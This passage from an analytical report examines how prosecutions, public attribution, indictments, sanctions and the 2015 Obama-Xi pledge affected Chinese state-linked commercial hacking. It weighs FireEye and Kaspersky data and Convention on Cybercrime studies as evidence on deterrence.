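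If the certainty of being caught matters most, employers can do a good deal to increase it. Toren found that many defendants stole shortly before leaving their jobs, and he recommends that companies consider checking the computer records of departing employees who had routine access to valuable secrets. Staff who knew about these checks would have reason to expect to be caught. The higher fines of 2013 increased only the severity of punishment, and they applied only to the offence that prosecutors seldom charged.

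### Effects on firms and on theft

The EEA is hard to evaluate because it took effect throughout the country at once, so there is no group of unprotected American companies to use for comparison. State laws are easier to evaluate. Most states have adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model civil law, at different times, so researchers can compare states that had adopted it with those that had not. The economist Ivan Png studied state trade-secret laws in two papers, which Dreyfuss and Lobel cite as evidence that the effects differ between industries.

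Png studied innovation and the choice between secrecy and patents, neither of which measures theft. Better legal protection might encourage a company to do more research, or to keep an invention secret instead of patenting it, even if the number of thefts stayed the same.

Job mobility is also an ambiguous measure. Dreyfuss and Lobel argue that the threat of prosecution discourages employees from changing jobs and employers from hiring experienced people, which slows the spread of knowledge. They cite a study of 154 semiconductor firms over 15 years, which found that after an employee moved, both the old and the new employer became more likely to cite each other's patents. The study suggests that industries lose some of this exchange when fewer people change jobs, but it does not show how much criminal law discourages them from moving. Because many thieves copy files when they leave a job,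 fewer departures could also reduce thefts even if employees were just as willing to steal.

For part of 2012, the Aleynikov ruling meant that section 1832 did not protect software like Goldman's in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, the states under that appeals court, while courts elsewhere could still read the law more broadly. A comparison of thefts from financial firms in the two areas would be hard to use as evidence on deterrence, because Congress closed the gap within months, state law still applied, and the number of thefts in either area is unknown.

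## Naming and indicting state hackers, from 2013

Most defendants under the Economic Espionage Act had worked for the company they stole from, and American police could arrest them. Hackers in a foreign army didn't face that risk, and until 2013 they rarely had to worry about being named. That February, the American cybersecurity firm Mandiant published *APT1* (2013), which linked a hacking group to Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Mandiant called the group APT1, short for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled intruders who keep returning to their targets.

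Mandiant had traced the group's thefts from 141 victims since 2006. It also released more than 3,000 technical clues, such as domain names and digital fingerprints of malware, that other companies could use to find the intruders in their own networks. Mcwhorter (2013), writing for the company in *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, explained that the decision to publish was difficult because Mandiant could lose much of its ability to watch the group.

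In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of the same unit with hacking into companies including Westinghouse, US Steel and Alcoa. According to *Persistent Enforcement*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study (Hinck and Maurer, 2020), these were the first public US charges to explicitly allege a foreign state's role in hacking. An indictment requires more than an official statement, which can rest on secret intelligence and blame a whole country. Prosecutors have to name individuals, persuade a grand jury that there is probable cause, and be ready to prove the case in open court. An indictment also gives the government a legal basis for arrests.

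Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former senior Justice Department official, thought the charges would be very hard to prove at trial without revealing a great deal about how the United States spies on China. A commentary excerpted in the Benton Institute's *The Chinese hacking indictments* called the charges "not merely pointless" but dangerous, because other countries could charge American military personnel in the same way. Hinck and Maurer report that no adversary had done so by 2020, although Russia had sanctioned Justice Department officials over the extradition of a Russian hacker.

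### What each kind of pressure predicts

Publishing a group's tools and infrastructure raises the cost of its next attempt (*c* in the inequality above), because defenders can block the exposed domains and malware and the group has to replace them. This is denial rather than punishment, and it should pause the group's activity for about as long as rebuilding takes.

Hackers charged by the United States may have to give up study, business or holidays in much of the world, because the country has extradition treaties with more than 100 others, according to *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?* (Maurer and Hinck, 2019). That should matter more to a contractor who can find other clients than to a soldier under orders. If these travel limits deter people, they should make it harder for governments to recruit hackers, but they are unlikely to stop those already in uniform.

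Naming hackers is meant to embarrass their country's political leaders. If the leaders mind enough, hacking by all the country's groups should fall, including those nobody has named, and it should stay low after the named groups have rebuilt. An indictment can also support later sanctions by putting evidence on the record. Sanctions can reach the companies that use stolen technology, so theft should fall most in industries that sell abroad or need American suppliers.

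### How the exposed groups reacted

*Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World*, a Mandiant presentation (Essner, 2014), describes how the hackers reacted to the report. On Monday 18 February, APT1 worked as usual. The report came out at ten that evening, and on Tuesday the hackers took their domains out of use, changed registration records and replaced their backdoors in victims' networks. Every suspected Chinese group that Mandiant followed reacted at the same time, which the company took as a sign of central control.

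Mandiant then measured the hackers' activity by counting the sessions in which they sent commands to computers they had broken into, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s APT groups can’t stop hacking US* (2014). It compared 2013 with the previous three years for APT1 and for APT12, a Chinese group that the New York Times had accused of hacking it. Both groups returned to work later than usual after the Chinese New Year holiday. They waited one to two months before resuming any operations and about six months before returning to their earlier pace, according to The Diplomat's *China Expands Cyber Spying* (2014). The Hacker News' *APT Groups Return* (2014) puts APT12's recovery at roughly 150 days. By midsummer, APT12's activity was well above its average for 2011 and 2012. APT1 replaced only the infrastructure that Mandiant had published and left the rest in place.

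Another security firm, Cyber Squared, found APT1 still operating with the same tactics two months after the report, according to SecurityWeek's *China's APT1 Still Operating Same Modus Operandi*. Both firms could be right if the group had resumed some operations by April but was still less active than normal.

The recovery is better established than the pause. Hackers who moved to new servers may have dropped out of Mandiant's sight for a while, which would make activity look lower than it was, but not higher. The figures also cover only two groups and come from a company that sells protection against them. Still, if exposure only made hacking more expensive, one would expect a pause of a few months followed by a full recovery. The effect of embarrassment should have lasted longer than it takes to set up new servers, although The Diplomat notes that Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance,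 which began that June, partly undercut Washington's campaign. Mandiant concluded that China's government thought the benefits of the spying outweighed the harm from an international backlash.

The 2014 indictment may have shifted the hacking to another Chinese agency rather than deterred it. *Attribution by Indictment* cites a November 2015 Washington Post headline reporting that China had moved commercial hacking from the military to a civilian agency after the charges. Hinck and Maurer mention researchers who later attributed a resurgence in theft to a shift from the military to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The September 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi also makes it hard to isolate the indictment's effect.

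Contractors can shut down more easily than army units. In November 2017 prosecutors made public charges against three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, for stealing trade secrets from Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble. Boyusec disbanded a month later. But researchers had already linked the company to the Ministry of State Security that May, so the indictment may not have been the cause. Boyusec's employees could also have gone on hacking for another firm.

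### Arrests abroad

Hinck and Maurer collected 24 American cases over state-linked hacking and online influence operations, with 93 foreign defendants. Police had arrested about six of them (6%). The risk to a typical hacker was lower still, because most never face charges. If prosecutors charged one state hacker in ten (an invented figure), the chance of arrest would be 0.6%. The count omits indictments that were still under seal, which could raise the chance of arrest somewhat.

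The few arrests may have had more effect than one would expect from their number. In June 2014, a month after the charges against the five officers, Canadian police arrested Su Bin, who worked at a small aerospace firm. He had given military hackers in China inside information that helped them pick out valuable files on the C-17 transport plane and the F-35 fighter. John Carlin, who oversaw the first indictments as head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, later wrote with the journalist Garrett Graff that the case had a large impact on Chinese thinking, although the public barely noticed it. Carlin had an interest in saying so, but the arrest did remove someone who knew what was worth stealing, and the Stasi's records show that productive informants were hard to replace.

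In October 2018 Belgium extradited Yanjun Xu, a senior officer of the Ministry of State Security, to face charges of stealing trade secrets from American aviation and aerospace companies. His case did not involve hacking. Canada arrested Karim Baratov, a hacker for hire who had helped Russian intelligence officers break into Yahoo, and an American court sentenced him to five years in prison.

Even hackers who are arrested may not spend long in prison. Nima Golestaneh, an Iranian who hacked an engineering company in Vermont, pleaded guilty after Turkey extradited him. President Obama then gave him a conditional pardon as part of the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. A state that can bargain for its people's release can lower the punishment they expect (*S*), even if the statutory penalty stays the same.

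Publicity also makes arrests less likely, because the accused then know to stay at home. Prosecutors can keep an indictment sealed and hope that the suspect travels, but then they give up the embarrassment and technical disclosures that a public indictment brings. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers who had come to spy on the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. The Netherlands expelled them instead of sending them to the United States, probably because American prosecutors had no sealed charges ready, according to Hinck and Maurer. The officers also carried diplomatic passports.

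### The case against the indictments

By the end of 2018 the Justice Department had announced several more sets of charges against Chinese hackers, and officials were still reporting large thefts. Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, called the strategy "a magnificent failure" when judged by its stated aims and the public record. They argued that travel restrictions and some embarrassment are tiny penalties compared with billions of dollars in commercial gains, and that nobody had explained how such penalties would change the Chinese government's decisions. Some of the thefts described in the later indictments took place after Xi's 2015 pledge to stop such thefts.

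They also argued that indictments could do harm, because a government that publishes its losses and then punishes nobody shows other potential thieves that its defences are poor and that it will not retaliate. Each indictment also reveals something about American surveillance.

Goldsmith and Williams argue persuasively that the costs to a state don't match its gains from theft, which is the inequality applied to a state. Continued theft is weaker evidence that the indictments failed, because theft might have been higher without them. Goldsmith and Williams offer no evidence that the publicity led anyone to steal more. They also acknowledge that secret cyber operations or trade measures might have been working alongside the indictments.

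The United States had hardly tested sanctions as a deterrent to Chinese commercial hacking. The Treasury had had rules for sanctioning hackers since April 2015 and had used them against Iran, North Korea and Russia, but by December 2018 it had not used them against China over commercial theft, which made the threat less believable. That month the administration considered sanctions alongside new charges against members of a hacking group called APT10, but the Treasury secretary blocked the sanctions for fear of upsetting trade talks.

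The government once acted against a company that allegedly stood to gain from the theft. In autumn 2018, the Commerce Department cut off the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua from American components, the same week prosecutors charged it with conspiring to steal chip designs. Losing suppliers hurts a manufacturer much more than an indictment it can ignore. But the case did not involve hacking, and one case is not enough to tell whether other companies became more careful.

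Carlin described charges as one of a set of tools for disrupting and deterring hackers. Maurer and Hinck argue that an indictment can also prove to sceptics that the government knows who was responsible, help defenders recognise an attacker, give victims some redress, justify sanctions, and spell out what the United States considers unacceptable. When prosecutors charged the APT10 hackers, twelve allies issued statements condemning China. In *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, Bund (2020) compared the 2014 charges with the February 2020 charges against four PLA members over the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. Bund concluded that indictments now had several independent aims and audiences beyond China's leaders.

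Williams called indictments on their own "a hopelessly anemic response" in Brookings' *The Dubious Strategy of Indicting the Chinese Equifax Hackers*.

The two sides mostly agree about deterrence. Maurer and Hinck accept that charges have not penalized states enough to stop them from hacking, and they expect each new set to have less diplomatic effect than the last. The two sides still disagree about whether the other benefits justify years of investigative work and the exposure of intelligence sources. Those benefits are real, but it is hard to show that a policy with six purposes has failed, and most of those purposes could be achieved without preventing any thefts. Maurer and Hinck's best hope for prevention is that charges will deter contractors and other proxies, who have more choice than officers about working for a state, but in 2019 they could not tell whether that had happened.

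### The i-Soon files

In February 2024, files leaked from one such contractor, i-Soon, a Chinese company that sold hacking services to state agencies. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, judged the files genuine with high confidence. They include long conversations between the founders, who worried about weak sales and the need for more staff and government contracts, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024).

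In September 2020 the Justice Department announced charges against three executives of Chengdu 404, a rival of i-Soon, over intrusions into more than 100 targets worldwide. The Record reports that an i-Soon executive reacted in a chat by asking whether i-Soon had any important business with Chengdu 404. So the executive did see the charges as a possible commercial risk.

The indictments don't seem to have made other companies shun Chengdu 404. In 2022 i-Soon, a customer, was late in paying it about $140,000. Chengdu 404 was still operating three years after its executives were indicted, when it sued i-Soon over a software contract. i-Soon also marketed a program for controlling malware that American prosecutors had named in the charges against Chengdu 404.

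This is the most direct evidence on how contractors regarded American charges, and it suggests they saw them as a manageable business risk. But part of the debt may have been for work done before the indictment. The files also come from one company, and they cannot show how many programmers turned down jobs there because they wanted to travel.

The leak did far more damage to i-Soon than the indictment did to Chengdu 404. Chinese police investigated how the files had got out. According to Risky Bulletin's *US indicts i-Soon and APT27 hackers*, the research group Natto Thoughts considered i-Soon finished as a contractor after the leak. American prosecutors made their charges against its staff public only in March 2025. A contractor depends on its government customers, who may care more about its ability to keep secrets than about whether its executives can travel to the United States.

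### Charges and seizures to 2026

The main Chinese cases show how the accused changed from soldiers to a mixture of intelligence officers, company employees and freelancers.

| Made public | Accused | Alleged theft |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Five officers of PLA Unit 61398 | Business secrets of Westinghouse, US Steel, Alcoa and others |
| November 2017 | Three Boyusec employees | Trade secrets of Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble |
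| October 2018 | Ten people, including two intelligence officers | Engine technology from a US-French aerospace venture |
| December 2018 | Two APT10 hackers | Data from IT service providers and their customers |
| February 2020 | Four PLA members | Personal data held by Equifax |
| September 2020 | Three Chengdu 404 executives | Data from over 100 targets |
| March 2025 | Eight i-Soon employees, two police officers and two freelancers | Emails and other data, some of it for resale |

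In the 2025 indictment of i-Soon's staff, the Justice Department alleged that Chinese ministries used a large network of private companies to hide their role. Two freelancers, Yin KeCheng and Zhou Shuai, had sold stolen American information to the Chinese government since 2011, according to the FBI (2025). The State Department offered up to $10 million for information on i-Soon and its government handlers. A reward that large could lead colleagues to inform on one another, making hackers more likely to be identified even if they remain unlikely to be arrested.

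The government has also targeted the hackers' equipment, as Just Security's *Disrupt, Don't Indict* had urged it to do instead of indicting them. On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department seized the internet domains behind QScan, a tool for finding vulnerable computers, and QTRouter, which relayed the hackers' traffic. *Dark models*, an opinion piece (Lee 2026), reports that the group that built both tools worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the PLA. The group had operated from May 2018 until June 2026, through every set of charges in the table from October 2018 onwards.

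A seizure doesn't require anyone to travel, and it takes effect at once. But if this group recovers as quickly as APT1 did, it will be back at full strength by early 2027. Rebuilding may also have become easier. Lee cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open-source AI models for reconnaissance and malware development.

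## The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi and its aftermath

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal commercial secrets over computer networks. Sixteen months earlier, American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking. By the time of the agreement, security firms were already seeing far fewer Chinese intrusions than in early 2014, and the number kept falling for months afterward. By 2018, American officials were saying that the theft had resumed.

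### What the pledge covered and left out

The two governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for the competitive benefit of companies or industries, and they counted trade secrets and other confidential business information as intellectual property (text reproduced in Conventus Law, 2015). The promise covered only "cyber-enabled" theft, so it did not apply to an engineer who carried files out on a memory stick. The theft also had to be for commercial advantage, which left out spying for military or political purposes. A government broke the promise only if it knew what the hackers were doing. In the White House's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama told reporters that Xi had said he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China.

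Xi's version that day was broader, at least in translation. He said neither government would engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property, and did not mention commercial advantage.

Most of the other terms concerned police cooperation. Both sides agreed to respond promptly to requests for information about malicious cyber activity, help investigate it and report the results, according to the excerpt in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, by Rennack and Theohary, also lists a commitment to promote norms of state behaviour in cyberspace. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review the timeliness and quality of the responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. This review was a much smaller task than checking whether theft had stopped.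 The agreement included no penalties or inspections.

### Sanctions and China's account

In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed the government to freeze the assets of people and companies involved in serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. In late August the press reported that officials were drawing up sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September, about a week before Xi arrived, Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop".

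After the deal, Obama still threatened to sanction Chinese hackers who persisted (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*). At the press conference he said the United States could use sanctions "either retrospectively or prospectively". Unlike the 2014 indictment, sanctions could have hurt Chinese companies that sold abroad.

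China denied any state theft. Before the summit Xi said his government did not support such hacking, according to IBTimes UK's *Cybersecurity high on agenda at US-Chinese talks*. His delegation's spokesman, Lu Kang, said any deal would depend on "mutual respect, mutual benefit and equality". China had suspended an earlier joint working group over the indictment of its officers. Chinese officials also described their country as a victim of hacking, including by the United States, and could cite many examples from the Snowden leaks. At the press conference Xi asked the Americans to raise complaints through existing channels and not to politicise the issue.

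If China's account were true, the pledge would have required no change in state policy, and any fall in hacking would have come from catching criminals. Xi also asked Washington to ease its export controls on civilian technology. Easing them might have reduced the incentive to steal, since East Germany's espionage was valuable partly because an embargo limited what the country could buy. USITO's *State Visit Outcomes Include US-China Cyber Space Cooperation* summarises the Chinese foreign ministry's list of the summit's outcomes, which included an agreement to avoid measures that restrict trade and investment in technology.

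### FireEye's count of intrusions

The best-known figures on what happened after the agreement come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, the American security company that had acquired Mandiant. It covers the activity from early 2013 to May 2016 of 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. FireEye counted a network compromise only when a group succeeded in entering a victim's network remotely. Its data came from Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, the networks it monitored for customers, and its security products. To decide whether a group was Chinese, FireEye looked at the group's tools, its working hours, the language settings in its malware and its choice of victims.

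They found 262 compromises, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. The monthly numbers appear only in a chart, so figures quoted elsewhere are partly estimates read from its bars. Segal, in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, gives 60 for February 2013 and under 10 for May 2016. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives over 70 for April 2014 and under five for May 2016. Chua (2017), in *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, estimated the months in between from the chart.

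| Month | Active compromises | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | About 60 | Segal |
| April 2014 | Over 70 | FCW |
| December 2014 | About 35 | Chua |
| August 2015 | About 15 | Chua |
| September 2015 | About 10 | Chua |
| May 2016 | Under 5 | FCW |

The monthly counts can't be of new break-ins alone, because 60 a month would have exceeded the total of 262 within five months. The chart's title refers to "active" compromises, so FireEye evidently counted an intrusion in every month that it continued. The count could fall because hackers broke in less often or because victims removed them sooner. If companies cut the average intrusion from six months to three, the monthly count would halve even if hackers broke in just as often. FireEye does not separate these causes, so some of the decline may reflect better defence.

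Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. It had tracked about 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, according to FCW. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the 13 include only groups that hacked companies in those places, and FireEye saw others targeting Russia and the Asia-Pacific region.

Some of the 13 groups still targeted technology companies. By March 2016, one had gathered files on navigation software at an American high-tech company. In April and May, three others broke into four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them. FireEye did not report seeing commercial files leave the network in any of the cases it listed from this period, although in some the hackers had packaged files as if to send them out.

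### Which explanation fits the timing

The monthly count had already fallen from over 70 to about 15 by August 2015, the month before the pledge. That drop was more than four-fifths of the whole decline, so the main cause must have taken effect by mid-2014.

Mandiant's exposure of APT1 in February 2013 came too early to be a good explanation for the decline on its own, since the count was higher in April 2014 than in the month the report came out. According to FireEye, publicity contributed indirectly by making the public aware of Chinese hacking, which probably gave the American government the political support to confront Beijing.

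The indictment of the five officers fits the timing much better. Prosecutors announced it on 19 May 2014, just before the decline began. The security researcher Matt Tait marked American punitive measures on FireEye's chart, and Chua reports that the main turning points coincided with them. However, it is easy to find a matching event once the curve is known. Xi set up a new army research centre for cyberspace intelligence on 26 June 2014, five weeks after the indictment, and that fits the start of the decline about as well.

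That centre was part of a reorganisation that began before the indictment and continued after the pledge. Xi wanted to centralise control of military hacking, and his anti-corruption campaign targeted officials who used state resources for their own purposes. An army hacker who sold stolen designs to a company on the side would have had good reason to stop. If the reforms caused the decline, hacking should have fallen as much in other countries as in the United States. FireEye reports a fall across all 26 countries combined, but its data don't allow that comparison because it gives no separate monthly figures for the United States, which accounted for 69% of the cases. The biggest change, which put military hacking under a new Strategic Support Force, came only on 31 December 2015.

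The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline, but it may explain the further drop in the summer of 2015. FireEye suggests that China may have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. Fear of sanctions and a wish for a successful summit would have had the same effect in the same weeks, so the figures don't show how much either contributed.

The pledge could have affected only the last part of the fall, but Chua argues that it accelerated and stabilised the decline. By his reading of the chart, compromises fell by 57% between December 2014 and August 2015, and by 70% between September 2015 and May 2016. The second fall was only from 10 to 3, so the decline slowed in absolute terms, and an error of one in reading the chart could remove most of the difference between the two percentages. Chua also found that the count varied less from month to month after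 the pledge, but any count that has dropped below 10 would be expected to vary less.

Porter (2017) writes in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* that the theft of American intellectual property declined steadily before the agreement and dropped rapidly after it. Porter was FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, yet the company's own report dated the rapid drop to before Xi's visit. He may have meant only the theft of American intellectual property, whereas the report's chart covers all intrusions in 26 countries. FireEye called the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes" and attributed the decline to a combination of Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure. It also saw no coordinated change in how the groups worked. One group used the same tools against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014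 until June 2016, with no sign that the agreement had affected it.

### Stealthier hackers and other targets

The hackers may only have become harder to detect. Segal points out that a lack of evidence of hacking does not prove it had stopped. He quotes Dave Aitel, a former National Security Agency official, who believed that China had moved to more sophisticated hacking and no longer needed to break into everything.

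If stealth explained the whole decline, FireEye's chance of noticing an intrusion must have fallen to about one-fourteenth of its earlier level. If it noticed half of all intrusions in April 2014, for example, it would have noticed under 4% two years later. Porter admits that some groups may have become stealthier, but argues that hacking on the old scale could not have continued without any security firm or victim noticing. That seems right, but a smaller number of well-hidden thefts could still have gone unnoticed, and those might be the most valuable.

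Chua examined the hackers' tools to test whether the groups had become stealthier. In 2016 a group called APT3 still used its old malware and relied on flaws in two ageing programs, Internet Explorer and Flash. APT10 had new tools, but one was openly available on the internet. This is weak evidence against greater stealth, because researchers can describe only the groups they have detected.

There is better evidence that some hacking moved elsewhere. Dark Reading (2016) reported in February that Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, had seen attacks by Chinese-speaking groups on Russian targets rise by 300% in two months. Kaspersky had also seen a sharp drop in attempts to steal American and British intellectual property in September 2015. It later counted 194 Chinese attacks on Russian industries in the first seven months of 2016, against 72 in all of 2015, according to The Japan Times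 (2016), so the monthly rate had more than quadrupled.

At least two groups seem to have changed targets. A Kaspersky researcher told Reuters (2016) that one, known as Mirage or APT15, had apparently stopped attacking the American energy sector and turned to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics. FireEye tracked a second group that stopped breaking into American organisations but kept using American servers, probably to attack others. Between 2015 and March 2016, the group hacked organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan.

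Displacement is unlikely to explain most of the decline, though. It began in mid-2014, well before the jump in Russian cases that Kaspersky reported. Many of the Russian targets were in defence, nuclear power and aviation, where the hackers may have wanted military information. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Fancy Bear Finds Its Way Into the Middle Kingdom* notes that nobody knew whether the Chinese state had approved these attacks or whether freelancers had gone looking for new victims once American companies were off limits. Kaspersky also counted attacks while FireEye counted active compromises, so we can't tell how much of the American decline the Russian rise offset.

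The Russian cases cast doubt on the value of a promise alone. China and Russia also had an accord on cyber security and non-aggression, but Kaspersky's chief security expert said Chinese hacking of Russian targets was going on despite it. As far as the public record shows, Russia's government was not threatening Chinese companies with sanctions over the hacking.

### Other counts

Almost everyone who wrote about the agreement relied on FireEye, so Chua looked for independent data in Hackmageddon, a log of cyberattacks that the security engineer Paolo Passeri maintains. The monthly average rose from about 73 attacks in 2014 to 85 in 2015, but only to 88.5 in 2016. Chua saw the slower growth as a possible sign of Chinese restraint. But it is very weak evidence about China, because the log covers attacks of all kinds from all countries and, as Chua acknowledges, his trend lines fit the data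 badly.

He also cites Verizon's annual figures, which fell from 548 cases in 2014 to 247 in 2015 and then rose to 328 in 2016. These figures also cover the whole world.

Other security firms gave more relevant evidence but did not publish detailed numbers. Symantec reported a considerable drop in Chinese espionage malware after the agreement. CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, said in October 2015 that several Chinese groups were still attacking American companies. A year later its co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch called the change in China's behaviour "the biggest success we've had in this arena in 30 years". Together with Kaspersky's observations, these reports make it unlikely that FireEye saw a decline only because of which customers it had.

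Chua also scored 16 attacks attributed to China using criteria that the legal scholar Michael Schmitt had devised to judge whether a cyberattack amounts to a use of force. The attacks became less damaging over time, but they shifted from military towards civilian targets. If China had stopped commercial theft, as it promised, and kept only its military spying, one would expect the opposite shift. Sixteen cases are too few for either trend to be strong evidence.

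He gives more convincing examples of cooperation between the two governments. Around the time of the summit, China arrested an unspecified number of hackers at the US government's request. That December it acknowledged that Chinese hackers had stolen records from the US Office of Personnel Management, although it called them criminals and denied any state role. Officials held three rounds of talks by the end of 2016, and Segal reports that a hotline was running by August 2016. These steps show that the pledge led to some police work, but not that the army or the intelligence services had stopped stealing.

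### Security firms as verifiers

The agreement included no independent way to check compliance. American intelligence agencies could watch Chinese hackers, but publishing what they saw might have revealed how they were watching. Security firms had evidence from their customers' networks and could publish it. In Porter's account, the security firm FireEye had over half of the Fortune 500 as customers and devices in more than 67 countries. This reach let it see broad trends that no individual victim could.

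Porter argues that these reports helped the agreement survive. Without public evidence that hacking was falling, a few ambiguous incidents could have dominated the US debate and persuaded people that China was cheating. He thinks firms should only supply information and leave governments to decide whether a country has broken an agreement.

FireEye sells protection against hackers, so it had little commercial reason to report that hacking had declined, which makes its finding more believable. It did have some reason to say that exposing hackers worked, since Mandiant had exposed them. FireEye's customers may also have been better protected than other companies, so thieves could have moved to firms that bought no outside security, or to subsidiaries and partners abroad. Porter accepts that either could have happened.

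The harder problem is that the pledge depended on intent. Analysts who see a hacker copy a file usually can't see who uses it. FireEye often found groups taking data, such as navigation technology, that could serve military and commercial purposes equally well. It said it could not always classify these cases without knowing where the data ended up. A pledge on model weights would have the same problem.

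Even Porter's favourable account in June 2017 describes a possible breach. He wrote that theft of clearly civilian technology had nearly stopped, but that hackers were collecting more business intelligence, probably to help Chinese companies in negotiations. The pledge covered "other confidential business information" as well as technology. If the Chinese state was behind that collection and Porter was right about its purpose, China broke the agreement.

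### Later pledges, renewed theft and the 2020 trade deal

China made a similar promise to the United Kingdom in October 2015, and the following month the G20 countries, including China, Russia and Brazil, accepted the norm against hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial gain. By June 2017 China also had agreements with Germany, Australia and Canada. Because these pledges began on different dates, countries with a pledge could be compared with countries without one, but only with monthly figures for each country, which FireEye's 2016 report does not give.

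The decline did not last. Late in 2016, FireEye was already describing the causes of the decline as "possibly temporary", according to IBTimes UK's *Nation-state hacking from Russia and China set to continue into 2017*. Some of the thefts alleged in later American indictments took place after the pledge.

The US Trade Representative concluded in March 2018, after an investigation into Chinese trade practices, that the Chinese government had carried out and supported intrusions into American commercial networks. An update that November found that China had not fundamentally changed its practices. The same month Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said publicly that China had gone well beyond the limits of the 2015 agreement. The trade investigation was also the legal basis for tariffs, which gave the Trade Representative's office a reason to argue that China was at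 fault. Neither the investigation nor Joyce's statement included counts over time like FireEye's, so the return of theft is harder to date and measure than the decline.

Kaspersky reported in 2017 that Chinese-speaking groups had attacked aviation companies in Russia and Mongolia and the energy sectors of India and Russia. These attacks show that the groups were active, but not that they had gone back to stealing American trade secrets.

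A return to commercial hacking from about 2017 fits the view that the army's reorganisation caused much of the earlier decline. Some researchers believe the Ministry of State Security took over this hacking, which would have ended the pause. But the threat of sanctions had also become less believable by then, because Washington had not carried it out and Obama had left office. The same pattern would therefore have appeared if China had kept its promise only while it thought sanctions were likely.

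The United States and China addressed trade secrets again in the "Phase One" trade agreement of January 2020, and this time China promised to change its own law. The law would make anyone, not just businesses, liable for misappropriating a trade secret, and it would explicitly count electronic intrusion as misappropriation. In civil cases, the burden of proof would shift to the accused once the owner produced reasonable evidence of theft. The police would be able to open a criminal investigation before the owner had proved an actual loss. China also agreed to stop officials from disclosing secrets that companies had to submit to regulators.

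Unlike the 2015 pledge, the trade deal had an enforcement procedure. If consultations failed, the complaining government could respond with proportionate measures such as tariffs. The deal could raise the chance of punishment (*p* in the inequality above) for a Chinese company or a departing engineer. It would do little to deter a state hacking unit, because a Chinese court is unlikely to try one for following orders. The deal also added no new promise about the government's own hacking.

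### A better test of cooperation between states

The evidence is stronger for a different agreement and a different crime. The Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, requires its members to outlaw common computer crimes and help one another investigate them. Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime deterrence and international legislation*, measured its effect on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic until it cannot serve its users. Their data cover 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008.

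Hui and colleagues chose attacks in which the sender uses random false return addresses. The victim's computer replies to those addresses, scattering messages across the internet, where sensors can record them. Researchers can therefore count the attacks without waiting for a victim to report them, which avoids much of the problem with police records. Some countries enforced the convention while others did not, so the study also had the comparison group that studies of the Obama-Xi agreement lack.

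Enforcing the convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. Of the 23 member countries in the data, 12 had made reservations, which means they had opted out of some provisions. HKUST (2017), a summary from Hui's university, reports a fall of up to 68.7% in countries that enforced the convention fully. Countries that made a reservation about international cooperation saw no similar decline. The obligation to preserve stored computer data for foreign investigators seemed particularly important. This suggests that attackers responded to a higher chance of being traced across borders, and not just to the existence of a new law.

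Part of the decline was displacement, as attacks increased in countries that did not enforce the convention. Displacement can also exaggerate the benefit of joining when members are compared with non-members. Suppose two countries each suffer 100 attacks, and one of them joins. If 6 attacks move from the member to the other country, the member has 94 and the non-member 106. The member then has 11% fewer attacks than the non-member, although the total is still 200. Hui and colleagues looked for displacement separately, so this invented example is an extreme case.

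In an earlier paper, *Cyber Attacks*, two of the same researchers used data on 62 countries from 2003 to 2007 and estimated that joining the convention reduced attacks originating from a country by 15.8% to 24.8% (Wang and Kim, 2009). The two results support each other, although they come from overlapping years and largely the same team. Countries also chose whether and when to join, and those that joined may have been improving their policing or network security anyway.

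The convention works by making governments help catch criminals they have no wish to protect. That could deter a freelance hacker, and perhaps a contractor who steals on the side. The police clauses of the Obama-Xi agreement might have worked similarly against such people. A hacker who steals on his government's orders has much less to fear, because that same government would have to preserve the evidence and hand it over.

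## Mass prosecution under the China Initiative, 2018 to 2022

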